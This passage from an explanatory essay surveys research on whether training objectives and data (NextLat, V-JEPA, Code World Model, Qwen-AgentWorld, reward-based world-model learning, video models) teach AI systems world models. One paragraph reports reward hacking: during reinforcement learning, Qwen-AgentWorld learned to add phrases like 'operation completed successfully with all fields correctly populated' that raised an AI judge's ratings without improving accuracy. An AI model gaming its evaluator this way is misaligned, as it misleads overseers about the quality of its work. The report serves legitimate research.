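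Changing the data worked better. The researchers kept ordinary next-token prediction but wrote each answer backwards, from the goal to the start. Every step then had only one possible continuation, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task. These comparisons used the same models and the same number of graphs, but the researchers didn't hold the amount of computing constant. The failure seems to come from the combination of the objective and the order of the text, since changing either one can fix it.

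Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories cause similar trouble. A novelist may have to settle a character's past before writing the conflict that depends on it, even though the reader sees the conflict first. Likewise, a salesperson's opening question may make sense only in light of the final offer. Nobody has shown that language models fail on such texts for this reason. Also, text that includes the writer's notes or working would put the plan before its result.

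### Predicting the next internal state

Transformers may also fail to learn coherent maps because they can look back at every earlier token, which leaves little need to keep a compact summary of the present state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called NextLat, which adds an objective that creates this need.

During training, a small second network receives the transformer's hidden state hₜ, which is its final layer of activations at token t, together with the next token xₜ₊₁. From these it has to predict the transformer's next hidden state. The total loss is

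L = L_token + λ₁ · distance(f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁), hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ · L_match,

where L_token is the usual next-token loss, f is the second network, and L_match measures whether the predicted and actual states lead to the same next-token probabilities. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the added terms count. After training, the transformer works without the second network.

This could help with the log of a lamp and its button. After a long series of waits, a transformer can still attend to the earlier presses. NextLat's second network can't, so to predict the hidden state at "look", it needs a hidden state during the waits that already contains "lit" or "dark". Teoh and colleagues proved that if the model predicts both the next token and the next state perfectly, each hidden state holds everything from the past that helps to predict the rest of the sequence. The second network is then a transition rule,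 with each token as the action.

The NextLat paper tests its method on the random walks through Manhattan from the original taxi study. It compares NextLat with plain next-token training and with two methods that predict several tokens ahead, one separately and the other as a joint sequence. "Effective dimensions" in the table measures how many independent directions the hidden states use, so a lower number means a more compact representation.

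| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid with 75% detours | Effective dimensions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160 |
| Several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 58 |
| Several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% | 216 |
| Next token and next state (NextLat) | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 53 |

NextLat was best or tied for best on every measure, but its lead was modest. It improved compression by 0.06 over plain training, and predicting several tokens separately handled detours just as well. Even NextLat treated two routes to the same place differently in 29% of cases.

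The set-up also differs from the original study's. The random-walk model in that study had 1.5 billion parameters and reached a compression score of 0.50 and a 74% success rate with the same share of detours. Teoh and colleagues got 0.65 and 85% from plain next-token training with only 88 million parameters. Their model had 48 narrow layers, whereas the original study's smaller model had 12 wider ones, and they trained it for six epochs (passes through the data) instead of one. They also tested only trips that could take at most 50 steps, half the original limit, which probably made the tests easier. These differences accompanied a 0.15 rise in compression, more than twice what NextLat added, even though the objective was unchanged.

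All four models trained on the same data for the same number of epochs, but they differed in size and computation. The model that predicted several tokens separately had substantially more parameters than the others, and NextLat needs extra computation for each step. In a timing test on a language model, looking eight tokens ahead, as in the taxi test, cut NextLat's training speed from 3.09 to 1.73 steps per second. A plain model given the same amount of computation might have closed part of the gap.

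The result was clearer on the star-shaped graphs. With the same 200,000 training graphs, NextLat was the only objective that solved close to 100% of new cases for all three shapes tested, including stars with seven arms. The researchers knew the path length and set NextLat to look far enough ahead to reach the goal, but the methods that predict several tokens had the same advantage. This is good evidence that changing the objective can fix a failure of next-token training without changing the data.

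The second network can also be useful by itself. The researchers trained small transformers on a puzzle about repeatedly rearranging five objects, using sequences of 12 rearrangements. The transformers failed on longer sequences, but the second network, started from the transformer's first hidden state and then run alone, was still more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36.

On ordinary text, the new objective made little difference. Teoh and colleagues trained models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The best version of NextLat raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%, but made next-token prediction worse by about 0.05 bits per token. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 73.6% on PIQA, the test of everyday physical tasks, and fell from 42.3% to 41.9% on Social IQa, the test of social situations. When Wettig's team changed the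 mixture of web pages instead, both scores moved by more than two points. The models and tests weren't matched between the two studies, but neither result suggests that next-token prediction holds back physical knowledge relative to social knowledge.

### Predicting pixels or learned features

Much of the detail in a video, such as the exact movement of leaves, is unpredictable and tells a viewer little about where objects are going. A model that has to predict every pixel may use much of its capacity on such detail, which raises the question of what a video model should predict.

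V-JEPA, a model from Meta, avoids this by predicting features. During training, the model sees a video with part of it hidden and predicts the activations that a slowly updated copy of its own encoder computes for the hidden part. The encoder can therefore learn to leave out details that are hard to predict. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA with a method from infant psychology. They showed it pairs of videos that were alike except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The model passed if its prediction error was higher for the impossible video.

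V-JEPA was right 98%, 66% and 62% of the time on three collections of such pairs, where guessing gives 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, two older models that learned mainly from text, also did only slightly better. The researchers had to test these two differently, by asking them which video was impossible.

Garrido and colleagues say that V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 differed in training data as well as objective, and they tested the main published version of each without matching model size or compute. Predicting features might explain the gap, but the study can't show that it does.

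Their experiments on V-JEPA alone are more informative. Training only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, left its accuracy close to chance, while instructional videos gave the best results of any single source. The instructional collection was much larger, but size doesn't explain its advantage, because 128 hours of it were enough for more than 70% accuracy on every property they considered, with computing held fixed. Hiding random pieces of each video instead of large blocks lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. Among models that all predicted features, the choice of videos therefore mattered more than the details of the prediction task.

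V-JEPA was close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. It also has no input for actions, so it can predict where a rolling ball will go but not what would happen if someone pushed it. These tests therefore cover only part of a world model.

### Tokens or continuous values

*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to an equal comparison, and its models did take actions as input. The researchers built four models that predict the next frame of a game. Two chose from a fixed set of tokens, as language models do, and two produced continuous colour values. Within each pair, one model generated the frame patch by patch and the other refined the whole frame over several rounds.

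All four models had the same training data and schedule. Their main networks were only roughly the same size, because each design needs different input and output layers. The researchers reported results at different amounts of training compute, so readers can compare the models at equal compute.

The main test was a simple version of Pac-Man on an 8-by-8 grid, with three ghosts that moved at random. The researchers divided each frame into patches of four cells. Since each cell has seven possible contents, 7⁴ = 2,401 tokens are enough to describe every patch exactly. This makes the comparison fairer than usual, because tokens usually lose some visual detail. The researchers could also use the game's rules to check whether a generated frame was possible, without requiring it to match one recorded future.

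With enough training, all four models predicted Pac-Man and the board almost perfectly in the next frame, but the ghosts were harder to predict. Over 64 generated frames, the token models kept the whole game valid more often than the continuous models at every level of compute. The continuous models made errors such as characters disappearing. In a 3D maze, the token models also did better over long sequences and needed less compute.

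A model can follow the rules and still have the wrong probabilities. Suppose a ghost is equally likely to turn left or right. A model that always sends it left never generates an impossible frame, but an agent that plans with this model would treat the right-hand corridor as safe. In Pac-Man, always choosing the most likely token gave the most valid games, while random sampling from the patch-by-patch token model gave the most accurate probabilities. The continuous models sometimes had more accurate probabilities than the token model that refined whole frames, although they broke the rules more often.

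The advantage of tokens may not extend to less orderly worlds. Tokens stood for exact arrangements of the board in Pac-Man, but for arbitrary bins in the orbit experiments, where continuous coordinates worked better. Parisot and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on driving videos in which a continuous model did better, though differences in image quality may have affected the result.

Still, the patch-by-patch token model was trained with the same kind of objective as a language model, and it learned the effects of actions well. Its data were unusually helpful because each record included the action and the frame that followed, and because the player moved at random. Random moves reflect no hidden expert knowledge that the model could wrongly treat as its own.

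## Keeping next-token prediction while changing the data to actions and video

Researchers can test whether records of actions and their results, like those from Pac-Man, would help large models by adding them to the training text while keeping next-token prediction. If the models then become competent agents, the main obstacle was information missing from ordinary text. If they don't, next-token prediction may be the problem, or the models may have learned the consequences of actions without using that knowledge to choose what to do.

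An ideal test would train two models of the same size on equal numbers of tokens, one on text and one on trajectories, without reinforcement learning. The large recent projects instead add trajectories to a model already trained on trillions of tokens of text and finish with reinforcement learning, so it matters at which stage an ability appears.

### Recorded play as a sequence of tokens

Decision Transformer, a system from 2021, turned recorded games into sequences of the form

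R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is what the player saw, a is what the player did, and R is the *return*, the total reward the player went on to collect. The network learned to predict the actions. To make it play well, an experimenter puts a high return at the start, and the network continues with actions that tended to precede such a return.

This can confuse luck with skill. Suppose half the players in the records took a safe prize of 1, and the other half took a lottery ticket that pays 5 one time in ten. The ticket is worth only 0.5 on average, but everyone who collected 5 had chosen it. A perfect predictor that starts from a return of 5 will therefore take the ticket. Starting from a return of 1 gives the better choice, but the experimenter has to know that beforehand.

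DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single network with 1.2 billion parameters for about 600 tasks, including Atari games, conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It converted images, words, button presses and joint movements into tokens. Its loss counted only words and actions, not what the network observed, so training didn't directly reward Gato for predicting what an action would do.

Most recordings of people doing things don't label the actions. A Minecraft video, for example, shows the game but not which keys the player pressed. An *inverse dynamics* model can infer a missing action from the observations before and after it. Zhu treats inverse dynamics as another form of conditional prediction, alongside policies and forward dynamics. For Video PreTraining (2022), OpenAI trained an inverse dynamics model on about 2,000 hours of play with recorded keys and used it to label about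 70,000 hours of internet video. A second network then learned to predict the next key from earlier frames. With imitation alone, this network could chop down trees and make a crafting table, but it made diamond tools only after OpenAI added reinforcement learning.

### Training on what programs do

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter language model, to predict both actions and their results. The team trained it first on 8 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text and code, then on another 5 trillion tokens, 30% of which came from data about how programs and computers behave.

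Some of these data were *execution traces*, in which each executed line of Python counted as an action and the values of the program's variables before and after it were the observations. For example, if x is 3 and the line is "v = x + 1", the trace continues with v = 4. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions.

Other data came from an agent that repaired software. The team gave it real projects with either a genuine bug or one they had introduced, for instance by swapping two variables. The agent typed commands, edited files and ran tests, and the logs recorded each action and the computer's response. The team kept 3 million logs, including failed repairs, because these also show how the computer responds. CWM learned to predict both the actions and the responses, but the team left half of the responses out of the loss because they were repetitive.

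CWM's training ended with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuning stage provides the most useful evidence about data. At first, the fine-tuned model solved hardly any problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, because it made format errors. The team then trained a copy with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the original model on the copy's best successful attempts. They did this three times, and the fine-tuned model's success rate on a single attempt rose to 30%, then 37%, then 43%.

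The fine-tuned model's success rate rose from almost zero to 43% because its data changed, while its own objective remained next-token prediction. But reinforcement learning produced the new examples, and the team kept only good ones, so rewards shaped the data without directly training this model. The early format errors also suggest that the model already had some of the necessary skill and needed to learn how to express it. This is good evidence that a next-token predictor can act fairly competently, but weaker evidence that it could learn to do so from records made without rewards.

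After its own reinforcement learning, the final model solved 65.8%. That figure isn't directly comparable with 43%, because the final model could write several solutions and submit the highest-ranked one.

### Correct results from the wrong commands

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) tested separately whether CWM could predict the result of a command and whether it could write the right command next. The test programs had five variables, and each line reordered their values. The model had the whole program in its prompt and had to write out each line, followed by the variables' new values.

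When CWM produced the whole trace itself, its accuracy collapsed on programs with more than 64 lines. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, 90% of its final answers were right after 128 lines. If errors were independent and never cancelled out, about 99.9% of its updates were correct. CWM had learned the transitions well, and most of its failures came from writing the wrong next line. After that, even a correct update gave the wrong values for the real program.

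Writing down the complete state after every line made this much easier than tracking it internally, because each update depended only on the previous line of the trace. But this makes traces long, and CWM ran out of space before reaching the end on 4.1% of the tests based on HumanEval, a set of short Python programs.

The model was also much worse at handling text than numbers or lists. It correctly predicted the results of all 70 programs that applied five functions in a row to data other than text. For text, Rahmani chose functions that CWM got right 95.3% of the time on average when each was applied alone. If the errors were independent, CWM would have been right about 79% of the time after five functions, but it was right only 25% of the time.

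Rahmani attributes this to tokenisation. The characters "-." form one token when they stand alone, but not when they are part of "a-.-.b". A model that has to split the text at "-." therefore can't find a matching token. As with the bins in the orbit experiments, data can contain every result in a form that makes the rule hard to learn.

### Predicting how seven kinds of environment respond

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) extended this approach well beyond programs. The team trained two models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, to predict how an environment would respond to an agent. The environments were software tools, web search, terminals, programming projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The models represented screens in text or code instead of images. For example, if an agent taps "Buy Now", the model writes the code for the checkout page.

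The table compares the training stages with those of CWM.

| Model | Stage | Data | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | Pretraining | 8 trillion tokens of text and code | Next token |
| CWM | Mid-training | 5 trillion tokens, 30% about how programs and computers behave | Next token |
| CWM | Fine-tuning | 100 billion tokens of examples | Next token |
| CWM | Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts at software, coding and mathematics tasks | Task rewards |
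| Qwen-AgentWorld | Continued pretraining | Trajectories, and texts on subjects such as law and medicine | Next token |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Fine-tuning | 7,094 examples of reasoning followed by a prediction | Next token |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Reinforcement learning | 92,308 trajectories | Ratings and automatic checks of its predictions |

Even the next-token stages sometimes differed from ordinary pretraining. Many responses in the trajectories merely repeated the agent's command. During continued pretraining, the Qwen Team counted only 5% of the tokens in such responses towards the loss, but every token in more informative ones, such as the contents of a file. This small change to the objective gives more weight to what an action reveals.

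The team also removed steps in which the screen didn't change, because these usually came from slow connections and could teach a model to copy the previous screen. That seems sensible, but it could introduce a bias like the one in the reports of frozen soup jars. Some buttons really do nothing, and a model that rarely trains on such cases may predict that every tap will change the screen.

In the reinforcement learning stage, another language model rated how closely each prediction matched the real response. Qwen-AgentWorld learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its ratings without making its predictions more accurate. Training meant to improve a world model had taught it something about its audience, the model that rated it. The team countered this partly with automatic checks that such phrases couldn't influence.

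The Qwen Team reports that agents trained in environments simulated by the model improved more than agents trained only in real ones. It also reports that training a model to predict environments before training it to act raised its performance on seven benchmarks. The second claim bears more directly on whether predicting consequences improves action. But extra training can help a model in many ways, so a higher score doesn't show that better knowledge of the environment was the cause.

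### Rewarding accurate predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (February 2026) seemed to provide more direct evidence. Yu, Peng and colleagues had a model attempt each training task several times and divided the logs into single steps. Given the history and an action, the model reasoned and then predicted the environment's response. A separate network converted the prediction and the real response into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and the model received a reward if the two lists were close enough. The training never rewarded the model for completing a task.

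The researchers used two tests. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin, in a world described in text. In τ²-Bench, an agent does customer service tasks by operating software and talking to a simulated customer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for ALFWorld and the newer Qwen3-8B for τ²-Bench. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
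|---|---:|---:|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Next-token prediction of the responses | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Rewards for accurate predictions | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Rewards for completing tasks | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Next-token prediction, then task rewards | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Prediction rewards, then task rewards | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The second and third rows used identical transitions, but the gap between 2.8% and 32.6% is weaker evidence against next-token prediction than it seems, because the model trained on next tokens predicted the responses without reasoning first and lost other abilities. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by 10.1 points, compared with 2.4 points for the model trained with prediction rewards. Fine-tuning it only to write the environment's responses may have made it forget how to act. Meta's team found it had to keep mixing earlier data into CWM's mid-training to prevent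 such losses.

The later rows support that explanation. After training with task rewards, the model that had first trained on next tokens did about as well on ALFWorld as one trained only with task rewards, so the damage was temporary, but there was no benefit either. Rewards for completing tasks also helped far more on ALFWorld than rewards for accurate predictions, so predicting consequences was a poor substitute for practising the task.

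In τ²-Bench, the model was trained to predict both how software responds to commands and how a simulated customer reacts to messages. The results don't show which of these accounted for the improvement.

Yu and colleagues tried to rule out the effects of extra training alone. They trained a model on the same data but rewarded it only for using the right format, and it completed just 15.1% of ALFWorld tasks. They concluded that the rest of the improvement came from learning about the world.

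### Wrong targets and coin flips

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (September 2026) tested that conclusion by comparing correct rewards with incorrect ones. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B with the same prompts and number of training steps. The first received rewards for predictions that resembled the true next observation, and the second for predictions that resembled an observation from a different step. For the third, a simulated coin flip decided each reward.

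The researchers then had each model attempt every task 64 times. They also used another language model to judge each model's predictions of 1,200 new transitions. ScienceWorld is a text environment with simple science tasks. In some ALFWorld tests, the prompts listed the actions available at each step.

| Test | Rewards | Success per attempt | Solved within 64 attempts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
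| ALFWorld, actions listed | No training | 11.5% | 56.2% | 46% |
| | True observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57% |
| | Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27% |
| | Coin flips | 30.4% | 87.2% | 53% |
| ALFWorld, no list | No training | 0.0% | 1.1% | 46% |
| | True observations | 9.0% | 52.9% | 57% |
| | Mismatched observations | 14.5% | 70.8% | 27% |
| | Coin flips | 14.3% | 74.1% | 53% |
| ScienceWorld, no list | No training | 0.7% | 9.5% | 37% |
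| | True observations | 1.7% | 11.5% | 72% |
| | Mismatched observations | 1.1% | 14.5% | 10% |
| | Coin flips | 1.3% | 16.0% | 34% |

With the list, training on true observations raised the success rate on ALFWorld by 25.8 percentage points. Training on coin flips alone raised it by 18.9 points. Replacing the coin flips with mismatched observations, which still show what the environment's responses look like, added 4.1 points, and matching each action with its true result added the remaining 2.8. These differences are rough estimates because the published uncertainty ranges cover variation between tasks but not between training runs.

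Without the list, the model had to infer which actions were possible. Knowledge of the environment should be more useful in that setting, yet the model trained on true observations did worse than the other two trained versions. The researchers also tried a different training method, in which a model learned from a copy of itself that was given the next observation. Training on true observations again led to much better predictions than training on mismatched ones, but the success rates were similar.

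The untrained model's failures help explain why random rewards worked. With the list available, 63% of its steps led to no action, often because it wrote an invalid command. It also spent about a quarter of its steps repeating the same cycle of actions. Training with random rewards cut these figures to about 20% and 2%, and training on true observations had nearly the same effect. All the trained models also considered alternative actions more often. A model can improve in these ways without learning anything new about objects such as apples or microwaves.

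The result seems to contradict the 15.1% that Yu and colleagues got when they rewarded only the format, but the way the training method calculates updates might explain the difference. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Once every response has the right format, they all get the same reward, so the rewards no longer change the model. Rewards set by coin flips nearly always put some responses above the average and others below it, so they continue to change the model. Rewarding the format may therefore have been too weak a control for the effects of training itself.

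### How far the result extends

Che and colleagues measured what the models wrote when asked for a prediction, which may differ from what the models relied on when choosing an action. Their results therefore don't show that an agent can do without a world model. In one example, the model trained on mismatched observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then heated it there anyway and completed the task. The wrong prediction was inert in the sense introduced earlier. The training could have taught the model to answer questions about the next observation incorrectly while leaving useful knowledge intact.

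Richens and colleagues' proof that acting well across many goals requires knowledge of transitions also still applies. But an agent that succeeds on 37% of household tasks performs far below the level at which the proof implies much about its knowledge of transitions. In these experiments, one kind of training improved action mostly for reasons other than better predictions.

Even that may not hold for other models, because the main experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. The researchers also used coin flips to train a related model that can process images, and tested it on websites. The share of tasks it solved within 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%, and its success rate per attempt rose from 11.5% to 12.7%. They didn't train a version on true observations for comparison, so this test can't show whether accurate information would have helped more.

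The result could depend heavily on the model family. *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues' earlier study of models trained on mathematics, found that random rewards improved some Qwen models but often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. If the same is true of agents, coin flips might account for much less of the improvement in another family.

Larger or newer models may also make better use of accurate predictions. When Yu and colleagues tried their method on τ²-Bench with three models, Qwen2.5-7B gained little, while Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved substantially. They suggest that a model needs enough reasoning ability to apply what it learns about an environment. Che and colleagues may therefore have tested a model that was unlikely to benefit. But Yu and colleagues didn't train the larger models on mismatched observations, so we can't tell how much of those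 models' gains came from accurate information.

Che and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2025 study of Rubik's cubes. Training a model to predict the cube's true state made that state easier to recover with probes, and models with more accurate representations improved more during later reinforcement learning. A cube has exact states and few possible moves, whereas many of Qwen2.5-7B's failures on ALFWorld came from invalid commands. Better predictions may begin to help once an agent can reliably carry out the actions it chooses.

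### Practising in predicted frames

An agent depends much more directly on a world model if it practises inside one. In Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game, an agent can play some real games and use them to train a model of how the screen changes. The model predicts the tokens of the next frame, each representing a small patch of the screen. The agent learns through reinforcement learning, practising partly in sequences that the model generates, called *imagined* trajectories.

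In *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that objects in these generated frames often appeared twice, vanished or changed into something else. Suppose a cow has a 60% chance of moving one square to the right and otherwise stays where it is. If the model samples the two squares independently, it puts a cow in both 24% of the time and in neither 24% of the time. Almost half the frames are therefore impossible, even though the probability for each square is right.

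The researchers corrected this after the model had made its predictions. Their program fills each square of the next frame with either a patch copied from the previous frame or a new one. It can copy each earlier patch only once, so the cow tends to end up in a single place. The method requires no change to the model's training loss.

With this correction, agents reached 72.5% of the maximum possible return after a million steps in the real game, compared with 68.6% for the earlier method with matching settings. The gap was larger after half a million steps, at 63.1% against 54.3%. This is fairly good evidence that better predictions can lead to better actions. The agent learned from what was predicted, so an enemy vanishing in an imagined game could teach it a bad habit, whereas Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld could choose actions without using its predictions.

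### Objects and forces in video

Video contains far more physical detail than text, and while the camera is running, it shows boring results as well as surprising ones. But like the Minecraft recordings, it usually doesn't include a record of the actions that caused the events. In *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used visible motion as a substitute for the missing actions.

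The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter transformer with next-token prediction on 3 million real video clips, or about 1.4 trillion tokens. Each training sequence contained the patches of one frame, the camera's movement if known, the movement of each patch, and the patches of a later frame. Extra tokens marked each patch's position, so the patches could be in any order. The researchers also left out varying amounts of the motion data, which taught the network to predict the later frame from whatever information remained.

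A user can then give the network a single image and a "poke", an instruction that one patch moves in a certain direction, and the network predicts how the rest of the scene moves. If the poke moves a bear's head, the network generates several plausible movements for the rest of its body. When the poked object is rigid, the network predicts that all of it moves, but when the object is soft, it predicts that only the part near the poke does.

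These predictions also show which parts of an image belong to the same object. The researchers poked a point in eight ways and grouped the parts of the image that tended to move with it. This method did best of those they compared on SpelkeBench, a test of how well a system finds things that move as a unit. SAM 2, a network trained on human labels, often separated parts that differ in texture but can't move independently. Next-token prediction on video can therefore teach a model about objects without human labels.

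A poke specifies movement, however, not force. It can specify the same movement for a balloon and a bowling ball, even though the ball needs a much harder push. Motion in a video also has causes that the model may not see. If flags and branches usually move together because of the wind, the model may predict that a poke to the flag will move the branches too. That prediction is reasonable for videos but wrong when somebody pulls the flag by hand. The model would be treating a deliberate action as evidence of a hidden cause, the wind, as in the self-delusion argument.

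A model can also produce plausible motion without having learned a general law. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulations of simple moving and colliding objects. The generators did very well on situations like those in training, and larger models and more varied data helped them combine familiar objects in new ways. They failed when speeds or sizes fell outside the training range. A model trained on slow and fast balls, but none in between, tended to continue a video of a medium-speed ball with a slow or fast one. It imitated the nearest training cases, even though the rule was simply that the ball keeps its speed.

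Kang's generators were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a video instead of predicting tokens one after another. The table shows how the objectives of several video models differ.

| Model | What it learns to predict | Next-token objective? | Input for actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and colleagues' model | Patches and their motion | Yes | Chosen movements and camera changes |
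| Craftax-classic model | Patches of the next frame | Yes | Game controls |
| Kang and colleagues' generators | Video with the noise removed | No | None |
| V-JEPA | Features of hidden parts of a video | No | None |

Diffusion is probably not the only reason for the failures, because the transformer trained on planetary orbits failed in a similar way with a next-token objective. In both studies, a model could predict its training data well by fitting familiar examples, and only a test outside those examples showed that it hadn't learned the law.
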